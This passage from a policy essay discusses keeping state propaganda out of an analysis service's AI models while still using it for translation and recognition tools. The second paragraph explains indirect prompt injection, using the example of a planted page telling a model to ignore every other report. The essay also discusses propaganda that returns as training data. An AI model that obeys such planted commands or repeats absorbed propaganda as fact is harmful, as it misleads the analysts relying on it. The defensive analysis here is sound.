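However, the documented failures of chatbots with Russian propaganda were largely retrieval failures, so this proposal puts the material where it has already caused problems. Showing the source isn't always enough, since some answers in Alyukov and colleagues' test linked to a Pravda site and presented it as one side of conflicting reports. A site's name can also mislead: Wikipedia editors apparently took crimea-news.com for a regional newspaper. Besides a site's address, the store would have to show who runs the site and which other pages copy it.

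An attacker can also plant commands, as well as false claims, in text that a model retrieves. This is called indirect prompt injection. NIST explains that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may treat text in a document as a command. For example, a planted page could contain an instruction to ignore every other report about the harbour. Keeping such pages out of training does not stop the attack, so a service would need to limit what the model can do while it reads them.

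The separation is also hard to maintain. Analysts may mark a summary as useful, and someone may later fine-tune a model on the summaries, which brings the propaganda back as training data. The provenance record can prevent this if each summary lists its source documents and inherits their restrictions. It can't help with propaganda that the service failed to recognise, such as official wording on a local company's website.

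A complete ban on training with state propaganda would cause problems for translation and sorting models, which need to learn a regime's stock phrases. A model built to recognise propaganda should also learn from correctly labelled examples of it. But a language model trained to continue text may learn to repeat a claim as fact as well as to recognise it.

The service could therefore train its recognition and translation tools on the propaganda and keep it away from the model that answers analysts' questions. This would cost more, because the service would have to maintain several models and a separate dataset for each. The translation model could still pick up a slant, so analysts would need to check important passages against the original. No public experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with training one model on everything, but the comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers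 could repeat Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment with the scripted articles in a retrieval store and count how many answers still favoured the government.
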